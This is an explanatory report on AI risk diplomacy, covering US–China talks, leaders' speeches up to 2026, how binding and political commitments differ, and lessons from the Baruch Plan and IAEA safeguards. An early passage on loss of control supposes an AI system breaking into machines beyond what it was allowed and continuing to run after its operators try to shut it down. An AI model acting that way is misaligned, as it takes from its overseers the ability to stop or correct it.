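# What leaders say about AI risk and what the major powers have agreed

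## What counts as talk and what counts as agreement

Since 2023 national leaders have warned one another about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at summits, at the United Nations and in direct talks between the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build most of the strongest systems. The results are called declarations, dialogues, consensuses, channels or accords. These names can refer to anything from a detailed promise to a sentence that one government wrote by itself after a meeting. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the dangers under discussion and of the forms that government promises take.

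### The technology and its dangers

Most of this diplomacy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing software, explaining a chemistry paper and drafting a letter. A frontier model becomes ordinary within a few years, so governments that write rules for frontier AI also have to decide how to recognise it.

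Misuse is the danger that criminals or terrorists will use a capable model to do harm they could not do alone, for example by having it find the weak points in a hospital's computers or explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The United States and China are both potential victims, so they share an interest in preventing misuse even when they agree on little else.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. This can happen even if nobody intends harm. A system pursuing a goal its operators gave it might break into machines they never meant it to touch, or keep running after they try to shut it down. A government cannot protect its people from this with precautions at home alone, because the accident may start in a laboratory in another country, where the government has no authority.

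Military escalation is the danger that the armed forces' use of AI will turn an incident into a war that neither government chose. A warning system can misread a radar track, and software that picks targets or responds to cyberattacks can act before a commander has understood the situation. The usual remedy is human control, which means that a person must make a given decision, though governments differ on which decisions and how much control. This is probably the hardest danger to negotiate about, because the systems are secret and each government is negotiating with a likely enemy.

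If an AI system escapes its operators in one country and breaks into a power grid in another, the victims may mistake the accident for an attack. This risk explains the interest in an incident channel, an agreed line for telling the other government about a serious AI accident or attack. Such a channel became a subject of US–China diplomacy in 2026.

### From a speech to a treaty

A speech is the easiest step for a leader to take. US officials decide what counts as an international agreement under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). Its example of a one-sided promise is a president who says he will send money to a country after an earthquake. Such a promise may be important, and can occasionally be legally binding, but it isn't an agreement because an agreement needs at least two parties.

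After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, which the other side need not accept. When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2022, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) stated that both men opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The United States Institute of Peace pointed out in *Three Key Takeaways from the Biden-Xi Summit* that the Chinese readout contained no explicit statement of that kind. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did tell reporters afterwards that nobody should use nuclear weapons or fight a nuclear war, but he did not mention threats to use them.

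A joint declaration removes that difficulty because every government endorses the same text. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, 35 states accepted a long text on borders, human rights and economic cooperation, which they intended to be politically but not legally binding.

Regular dialogue adds a schedule, which guarantees that delegates will meet but not that they will settle anything. For example, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee began meeting in Geneva in 1962. According to the introduction printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the committee later added members and changed its name several times, finally becoming the Conference on Disarmament.

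A working mechanism has a defined job and a procedure for doing it. The International Boundary and Water Commission, which the United States and Mexico run together, makes decisions about their shared border and rivers, and the US government can approve each one separately. These steps do not always come in the same order. A mechanism can lead to a binding agreement, but it can also follow from one, as this commission did from a series of treaties.

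The last step is a binding agreement, such as a treaty, that creates duties under international law. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Unlike ignoring a declaration, breaking such an agreement violates international law.

A document's title does little to determine whether it is legally binding. The State Department treaty office's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* tells negotiators who want no legal duty to avoid the words "treaty", "agreement", "Parties", "shall" and "entry into force", and to write "Participants" and "should" or "intend to" instead. It also warns them that the United States regards some memoranda of understanding as binding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the main test is whether the parties intended to be legally bound. The wording must normally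 also be specific enough for someone to judge whether a government has kept its promise. The stock example of wording that is too vague is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system".

### Why a political commitment can matter

A political commitment is a promise between governments that creates no legal duty, so a later government can drop it without breaking any law. Governments still make such commitments, partly because no legislature has to vote on them and partly because they can cover subjects, such as weapons and intelligence, where neither side would accept a legal duty.

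*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of the US Congress, notes that non-binding documents can still carry strong moral and political incentives to comply. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act. The year after the Soviet government signed it, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to record the government's breaches of the human rights passages, and they could quote the text it had signed.

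American senators have worried more that such promises are too strong than that they are empty. In a 1969 report that Mulligan cites, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained of "commitment by accretion", in which presidents repeat an assurance so often that it seems as solemn as a ratified treaty. In 2022 Congress ordered the executive branch to report and publish non-binding documents likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, which suggests that it saw them as more than talk. But the law has a large exemption for documents that officials conclude under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which could cover an understanding between two militaries about AI.

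### Five questions for every case

Legal form is therefore only part of the matter. A binding text can be too vague to change anyone's conduct, and a political commitment can set out exactly who will do what. Five questions bring out the difference, and they apply to every case from the first AI summit to the latest US–China talks:

- Is there a text that both sides published? Where there are only two readouts, the governments may have agreed on less than either one implies.
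- Does it oblige anyone to do anything specific?
- Does it name an office or a date? Without one, nobody in particular is late.
- Can anyone check compliance? Diplomats call the means of doing so verification.
- What happened afterwards?

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a good test case because it was a small agreement between two hostile governments. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) describes such a line as a quick link between leaders to reduce the danger of accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. The need for one became obvious during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between the two capitals took hours. The Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reproduces the American position that the two governments should generally keep the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.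 Their representatives at the Geneva disarmament committee finished the text and signed it on 20 June 1963.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a single text, in English and Russian, which the State Department published in the US treaty series as *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding* (1963). Because the text was shared and public, neither government could give its own version of what it had promised.

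The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* set specific duties. Each government had to arrange the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The annex also specified the equipment. The Soviet Union would supply four sets of teleprinter equipment for messages in Russian and the United States four sets for messages in English, each with a year's spare parts, and neither would charge the other. The United States would also provide encoding machines for the Moscow end, and the Soviet Union would pay for them.

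The commitments are weaker on dates and responsible agencies. The governments promised to build the link "as soon as technically feasible" but set no deadline, and they promised to designate the responsible agencies but didn't name them.

The memorandum did not provide for inspectors. They were hardly necessary, because each side could tell whether its messages got through, but not whether officials at the other end then took them quickly to their leader, as they had promised.

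The hotline's later history is the best evidence in its favour. The line opened that August. The introduction to the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) recounts that the two governments agreed to update it in 1971, after a special working group from their arms-limitation delegations had negotiated the terms. They modernised it again under agreements of 1984 and 1988. The hotline was a confidence-building measure, a modest step to reduce misunderstanding without limiting capability, and the two governments kept it up for decades while still building weapons against each other.

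### How a US president commits the country

The hotline text was a memorandum of understanding, but it used "shall" throughout and took effect the day it was signed, without a Senate vote. That was possible because American law gives a president more than one way to make a commitment.

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty. In American usage, the word covers only agreements that the executive branch negotiates and signs and that the Senate must consent to by a two-thirds majority before the president can ratify them. The two-thirds requirement is one of the obstacles to any AI treaty. The Senate may attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them.

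An executive agreement is equally binding under international law but does not go to the Senate for that vote. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements take this form. The president still needs authority from an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or his own constitutional powers. In May 1972 the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and, on the same day, a five-year interim agreement on offensive nuclear weapons. The first was a treaty in the American sense, while the second was an executive agreement authorised by ordinary legislation in both houses of Congress.

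Whether a president can choose freely between these routes has long been disputed, and the courts have declined to settle which subjects require a treaty. By custom, arms control usually requires one. A 1961 statute, as later amended, also generally bars the executive from committing the country to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or further legislation. That rule could well cover an agreement to cap the military use of AI, but it would not cover an agreement to set up a telephone line for AI accidents.

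A political commitment requires the least of the president. The executive branch claims the power to make one without Congress, though members of Congress have contested the extent of that power. The State Department's lawyers decide whether a document is a binding agreement or a political commitment, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires officials to put binding oral agreements in writing.

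Even a binding agreement may not be enforceable at home. American courts will not apply some treaty provisions until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A president who promised another government that American AI companies would submit to inspection might still need a law to make them do it.

### How China's government does so

In China the State Council, the cabinet under the premier, concludes treaties and agreements, a power that Article 12 of *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023) restates. An older statute on treaty procedure, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), sets out the steps. It was passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which acts for the NPC, the national legislature, between its yearly sessions. The Foreign Ministry, alone or with another department, draws up the Chinese draft, and the State Council decides whether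 to negotiate and sign. A ministry may sign an agreement in its own name on matters within its field but must refer major questions upwards.

The State Council then sends signed treaties and "important agreements" to the Standing Committee, which decides whether to ratify them. If it approves, the president ratifies them. These include political treaties, border and extradition agreements, any agreement inconsistent with Chinese law, and any that the parties have made subject to ratification. In April 2026 the Standing Committee ratified a treaty of friendship with five Central Asian countries, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2026). Lesser agreements need only be approved by the State Council or put on file. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists no bill to revise the 1990 statute.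 The statute covers treaties, agreements and other documents of that nature, so a leaders' statement without legal force appears to fall outside the procedure.

Under regulations in force since January 2023, Chinese officials must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Central Committee of the Communist Party before concluding them, as Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) reported. The fields include diplomacy, the economy and security, so a treaty with the United States on AI would almost certainly qualify. Article 13 of the 2023 law puts the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, in charge of military contacts, so Chinese diplomats cannot settle the military uses of AI by themselves.

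The hardest American vote on a treaty comes after the signature, when senators can undo years of negotiation. China's party leadership considers a major treaty before anyone signs it, so a Chinese signature is better evidence of a settled decision than an American one, though outsiders see much less of how the leadership reached it.

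## How national leaders describe AI risk

Most people learn their government's view of AI from speeches. Since 2023, national leaders have described AI as a danger to everyone, a race against a rival, and a benefit that rich countries might keep to themselves. Each description affects which agreements seem sensible or foolish.

### Danger, race and development

A leader who calls AI a common danger is claiming that an accident or attack in one country can hurt people in all the others. On this view, a country benefits when a rival takes safety precautions or when an agreement makes both sides more careful. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, described AI as a common danger in a speech at the Royal Society in London in October 2023. He warned that AI could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control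 of it completely. Borrowing from a statement by AI researchers and executives, he compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. But he told his audience not to lose sleep over it and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has no national AI industry to protect, speaks more bluntly. He calls runaway AI an existential threat, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

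If governments see AI as a race whose winner gains a large and lasting advantage, each would like its rival to slow down while it keeps going itself. Each will suspect that a proposal for common limits is a trick, and will want proof that the other side is complying before it gives anything up. Vladimir Putin made the best-known statement of this view in 2017, when he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. By November 2023, he was more worried about dependence on foreign AI. At an AI conference in Moscow, he complained that Western models ignored Russian culture and called a foreign monopoly in Russia dangerous.

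Leaders who treat AI as a tool for development see exclusion from it as the danger. They ask for access, training and open-source models (which anyone can download and adapt), and they tend to see export restrictions as part of the problem. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, asked for access for poorer countries at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Xi Jinping did the same that November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025) calls for AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", offers to help close the "AI divide" in the region and promotes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

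Leaders often use two of these ideas at once. Emmanuel Macron invited governments to Paris to discuss common rules for AI, and argued at the same summit that Europe must simplify its own rules and catch up. At APEC in November 2026, Donald Trump praised American leadership and then described an American invention that would bring extraordinary opportunities to people worldwide (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). Xi's concern for poorer countries also has a competitive side. When he said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, he almost certainly meant the United States.

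The table compares ten speeches and meetings. A dash means that no comparison stood out.

| Leader | Date | Venue | Danger named | Comparison | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 19 September 2023 | UN General Assembly | AI as a weapon of oppression; technology that governs people | – | Rules to make AI safe before release |
| Sunak | 26 October 2023 | Royal Society, London | Terrorist weapons; loss of control | Pandemics and nuclear war | An expert panel inspired by the UN climate panel |
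| Putin | 24 November 2023 | AI conference, Moscow | Dependence on biased foreign models | – | Russian models and a new national strategy |
| Macron | 10 February 2025 | AI summit, Paris | Europe falling behind | The fast rebuilding of Notre-Dame | Simpler rules and quicker construction |
| Modi | 11 February 2025 | AI summit, Paris | Lost jobs, deepfakes, cyberattacks | Earlier technologies that changed work | Access for poorer countries; open-source systems |
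| Xi | 1 November 2025 | APEC, Gyeongju | A divide between countries with and without AI | – | A World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Guterres | 22 September 2026 | UN General Assembly | Shared existential risks | US–Soviet talks in the Cold War | A US–China dialogue |
| Trump | 22 September 2026 | UN General Assembly | Global control of AI | Failed climate predictions; the Industrial Revolution | No international regulation |
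| Trump | 19 November 2026 | APEC, Shenzhen | Unspecified "bad elements" | The Industrial Revolution | Careful management without "globalist regulation" |
| Xi | 19 November 2026 | Meeting with Trump, Shenzhen | Safety risks; loss of human control | – | Communication and coordination |

### Trump's language in 2026

Trump's fullest statement came on 22 September 2026, at the UN General Assembly in New York. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* quoted him as saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. A long extract in *Trump* (2026), from the conservative American website RedState, shows that he relied heavily on the idea of a race. He told the delegates, echoing Putin, that whoever wins AI "wins", and that America was ahead of China "by a lot". He said that "we have to be careful", but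 his policy was "to encourage it, not rein it in".

Trump based his case against the people who warn about AI on a comparison with climate change (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He argued that "the very same people" who had once expected global warming to kill everyone within 12 years now expected AI to do it. This argument is weak. The 12 years come from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which gave 2030 as a date for deep cuts in emissions if the world was to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, and did not predict that everyone would be dead by then. They are also not the same people, since the critics Trump was quarrelling with that month included the heads of leading AI companies.

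Trump has also described the American lead inconsistently. He told the UN it was large while rejecting international rules. In November 2025, while attacking AI laws passed by American states, he warned that China could "easily catch" up, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025) reported. He used both descriptions to argue for fewer rules, although a large lead and a fragile one would normally call for different policies.

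Trump's position on "guardrails", the usual American word for safety rules and limits, is less clear. Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, reported on 13 September that he was not against some guardrails, although he complained of "negative forces" making false predictions. The next day, responding to AI executives who wanted more oversight, he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). By the end of the month, he was citing the Department of Justice and the FBI as guardrails. "If they do bad things, I have a DOJ, I have an FBI," he told Time magazine, according to a summary of the interview in News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026).

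A prosecutor can punish a company for breaking the law and may deter others from doing so. But prosecution mostly comes after the harm, so it is a poor safeguard against loss of control.

In November, just after midterm elections in which his party did badly, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails." *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as a sign of some openness, partly because he also seemed willing to work with Democrats on safeguards. His remark was less of a change than it looked, given what he had said on 13 September. But he said regulation must not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he wrongly claimed had no such restrictions. China has regulated public generative AI services, such as chatbots, since August 2023.

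Trump then went to Shenzhen for the APEC leaders' meeting. On 19 November he said that AI was "almost completely good", but that "it's got some bad elements" that needed very careful management. In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that might "control or stifle" the technology. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) led with his opposition to regulation, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* included his warning in the headline.

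Neither report has him saying what the bad elements are. He was more specific earlier, in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025), where he talked about biological weapons and proposed using AI to help enforce the ban on them.

### The change of name

Trump told a Washington audience in July 2025 that he "can't stand" the word "artificial" and called AI "genius". At the UN in September 2026, he announced that US government documents would instead say "super intelligence", or SI, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported the change as an instruction for US documents, but Trump also hoped other countries would adopt it.

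Xi was in Washington for a state visit that same week. The White House claimed that he and Trump had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump himself wrote on social media only that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied this.

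An unnamed Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied for Beijing on 26 September. The spokesperson said China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to the official English version, Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the technology was still advancing and that the parties could keep talking "to seek consensus". This suggests they had not yet reached one, so the White House had probably claimed too much. The reply was polite, avoided contradicting Trump just after a friendly visit and committed China to nothing. The official English texts of Xi's speeches in Shenzhen two months later still used "artificial intelligence".

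The name has caught on better with the US government and its media. The American readout of the September visit used it within days of the UN speech. By late November, the US-funded broadcaster VOA was writing about military decisions made with "SI (commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI)".

The administration's use of "superintelligence" is confusing because the word already has another meaning. Researchers use it for AI far beyond human ability, and Sunak used it in 2023 for the kind of system that humanity might lose control of. The same VOA article quotes an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. It also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence", by which she means systems that nobody has built. A reader who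 follows the administration's usage could think that she wants to ban software people already use. Negotiators would have to define the word before they could put it in any agreement.

### Xi and "human control"

Xi's vocabulary has changed much less. He now tells American presidents that AI must always remain under human control. That phrase appeared in a code of ethics for AI developers that a Chinese government committee published in 2021, and again in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi announced in October 2023. He used it in September 2026, around the time of his visit to Washington, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. On 19 November he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state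 newspaper.

The phrase is easy to repeat because it can mean several things. An engineer may take it to mean that operators can always shut a system down, while a general may think of a person approving each strike. A Communist Party official could include control over what a chatbot tells the public about politics. In the published account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi did not say which meaning he intended. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, later said more narrowly that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included this.

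Xi does not warn every audience about AI's safety risks. Within a few hours of warning Trump about them, he chaired the APEC leaders' meeting. The full text of his remarks there, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community* (Xi, 2026), called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", encouraged "the broad application of AI" and mentioned no danger from AI. His speech to business leaders the day before, *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026), also presented AI as a source of growth and invited foreign companies to share in it.

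The difference could be tact, since heads of government at a trade meeting expect to hear about trade. But it is also consistent with China discussing the dangers of AI with the United States, the one country that can match its AI industry, and offering development to everyone else. Trump did nearly the opposite that day. He mentioned "bad elements" to the whole meeting, while Global Times, relying on Xinhua, reported no remarks by him about AI in the private talks. This is only weak evidence that he made none, because a Chinese account might omit some of what he said.

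### What studies of official language have counted

To measure how often leaders say something, researchers collect a set of documents, decide on categories and record which documents fit each one. This is more reliable than picking out striking sentences.

For *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles from governments, companies and other organisations. They coded the documents by hand and found 11 recurring principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, and no principle appeared in all 84. Solidarity, the principle closest to Xi's and Modi's argument for sharing, appeared in only six. This may be partly because rich countries produced most of the documents.

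*Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, closely compares the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, but used that claim to justify quite different plans for the state, the market and society.

Neither study covers leaders' speeches, and both use documents from before the warnings of 2023, so we can't use them to determine whether presidents now talk more about danger than about competition. Any new count will also have to account for Trump's new vocabulary. A search of American documents for "artificial intelligence" will miss many of those written after September 2026, and a search for "superintelligence" will show a sudden rise in mentions that may not refer to the danger usually associated with the word.

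### Cheap talk or preparation?

Leaders' warnings about AI may be what economists call cheap talk, messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody, and leaders may adjust them to suit each audience. Or the warnings may prepare people for later agreements. Voters, officials and foreign governments who have heard a leader describe a danger for years would be less surprised when that leader signs an agreement about it.

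Political science offers some theoretical support for the second view. James Fearon argued in 1994 that audiences at home punish leaders who make public threats in a crisis and then back down. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in 2011 that leaders recognize this risk and usually avoid it by speaking vaguely. Statements about AI are vague enough that voters could not catch Trump breaking a promise about "bad elements", and foreign governments could not prove that China had let AI slip out of "human control".

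Timing also favours the sceptics. On 22 September Trump rejected global control of AI and ridiculed the people who warn about it. Four days later his government and China's announced a channel for AI incidents, which officials had already been discussing when he spoke. Someone who had heard only the speech would probably have predicted no agreement of any kind, although the word "globalist" might have suggested that his objection was narrower. He was attacking rules that an international body might impose on American companies, and a communication line between two governments imposes no such rules.

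The best evidence that leaders' public statements can prepare the way for later agreements is from November 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had announced a similar policy for its own arsenal in 2022, and Xi had been promoting human control of AI in general since 2023, so each leader could agree without contradicting what he had told people at home. These earlier statements made the agreement easier to reach, though they may not have caused it.

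Leaders' statements can also make a later agreement harder to reach. Trump has told his supporters that fears about AI are like false predictions about the climate and that only China gains from limits on AI. If he ever wanted a treaty with Xi to restrain the most capable systems, he would need two-thirds of the Senate, including many Republicans whose voters have heard him say this.

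## The nuclear comparison and the idea of an atomic agency for AI

Rishi Sunak compared AI to nuclear war to describe how bad the danger might be. Others have used the comparison to propose an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that governments do not divert it to weapons.

### The proposal and its rivals

The best-known version is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman and two colleagues used "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not Trump's. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies deployed their models. Companies could follow the rules voluntarily at first,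 and individual countries could then make them compulsory. Projects below the threshold, including the products OpenAI was then selling, would need no licence or audit.

Three weeks later, on 12 June 2023, António Guterres told reporters that experts had called AI a threat on a par with nuclear war (UN, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing*, 2023). He said he would be "favorable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA (China Daily, *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body*, 2023). He liked the model because the IAEA is based on knowledge and has some regulatory powers (Fortune, 2023). But only the UN's member states could create such a body, and they have not done so. The advisory group he appointed considered an agency and decided in 2024 not to recommend one yet.

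Support for the idea now comes mainly from executives and scholars. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in February 2025 combining an IAEA-style monitor with a shared research laboratory. Altman told the AI summit in New Delhi a year later that the world might need something like the IAEA. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for AI that September, so American support looks very unlikely for now.

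The shared laboratory would resemble CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to share the cost of machines too expensive for any one of them. An AI version would pool computers and researchers. It might study only safety or build the most advanced systems itself. Like CERN, it would have no authority over other laboratories, so it could not stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. CERN also publishes its results, but it would be reckless for an AI laboratory to publish a model that could help make a biological weapon.

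A scientific panel would do less than an atomic agency. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments, which approve its summaries line by line, but it cannot tell anyone to cut emissions. An AI panel could give governments a common account of the risks, as Sunak wanted and as the UN's new scientific panel is supposed to do. But the IPCC takes years over each major assessment, and developers would release and replace several generations of AI models in that time.

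In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss the IAEA, but most also stress that it is a poor model for AI. Several propose combining parts of different institutions. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it does little to support creating a similar agency for AI.

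### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The first proposal for an atomic agency was much bolder than the IAEA. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) use that proposal to ask whether rival governments can agree to control a dangerous technology before an arms race begins.

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Their expert advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections would not be enough. They proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's supplies of bomb material and carry out all dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" material,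 which the experts wrongly thought nobody could use in a bomb. Plans for AI that depend on a future technical safeguard could fail in the same way.

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was closer to a compulsory CERN than to today's IAEA. OpenAI's 2023 post also suggested a similar joint project by major governments, which existing AI efforts would join.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate at the UN, rewrote the plan. When he presented it on 14 June 1946, he said, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). The earlier plan had relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no country able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. He also left most mining and refining to private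 companies.

The order of events was a worse problem for Moscow. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first have to allow a survey of its resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

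Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed Baruch's order by starting with disarmament. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. When the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on the Baruch Plan in December, ten members supported it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

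Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials saw the bomb as the only way to defend Europe with a small army, and believed their lead would last. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. They conclude that better policymaking probably would not have saved the plan, but warn that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side.

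The problem of who goes first would recur with AI. In a study included in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a rival will never see a proposal as fair if it makes one country's lead permanent. A freeze on frontier AI while American companies are ahead would look much like such a proposal to Beijing, whatever Washington's motives.

### The smaller bargain

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. President Eisenhower revived the idea of an agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN in December 1953, and governments founded the IAEA in 1957. The IAEA mainly helped countries use nuclear energy while checking that they did not use that help to make weapons. It did not own the world's uranium or replace national programmes.

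The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave the agency a much larger job. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to civil nuclear power. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They did not have to accept inspections, though all five have since voluntarily opened some civil plants to inspectors.

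People who call for an IAEA for AI often overlook this exemption. Such an agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, and the IAEA has no general right to inspect either country.

Boudreaux and colleagues say the NPT became possible because the superpowers could already destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. This suggests that Washington and Beijing might agree more easily to keep dangerous AI away from others than to limit themselves. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, takes a similar approach. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

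*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares an AI version of the NPT, verified limits on AI, and an international monopoly like the one Oppenheimer's group wanted. It argues against expecting limits because it finds no clear historical example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A non-proliferation agreement avoids that difficulty because it would not restrict the major powers' own programmes, but it would also do nothing about an accident in one of their laboratories.

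### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards begin when a government declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where the material is kept and how its plants are laid out. The government then reports any changes. Each plant's operator keeps accounts of the material, much as a warehouse tracks its stock.

The second step is to balance those accounts. At regular intervals, the operator measures everything in a defined part of the plant and works out how much is missing:

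missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a storage site begins with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and sends out 30. It should have 110. If the operator can find only 107, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The cause may be theft, dust left in the pipes or a weighing error.

Inspectors then check the accounts. They count containers, weigh some of them, take samples for analysis and compare the plant's records with those of its suppliers. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

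The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing nuclear material matters. If roughly this amount is missing, the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from it, even after allowing for material lost in manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg |
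| Uranium-235 in less enriched uranium (below 20 per cent) | 75 kg |

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within about a year if it would need further enrichment.

This system works less well at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, which is why the cameras and seals are needed.

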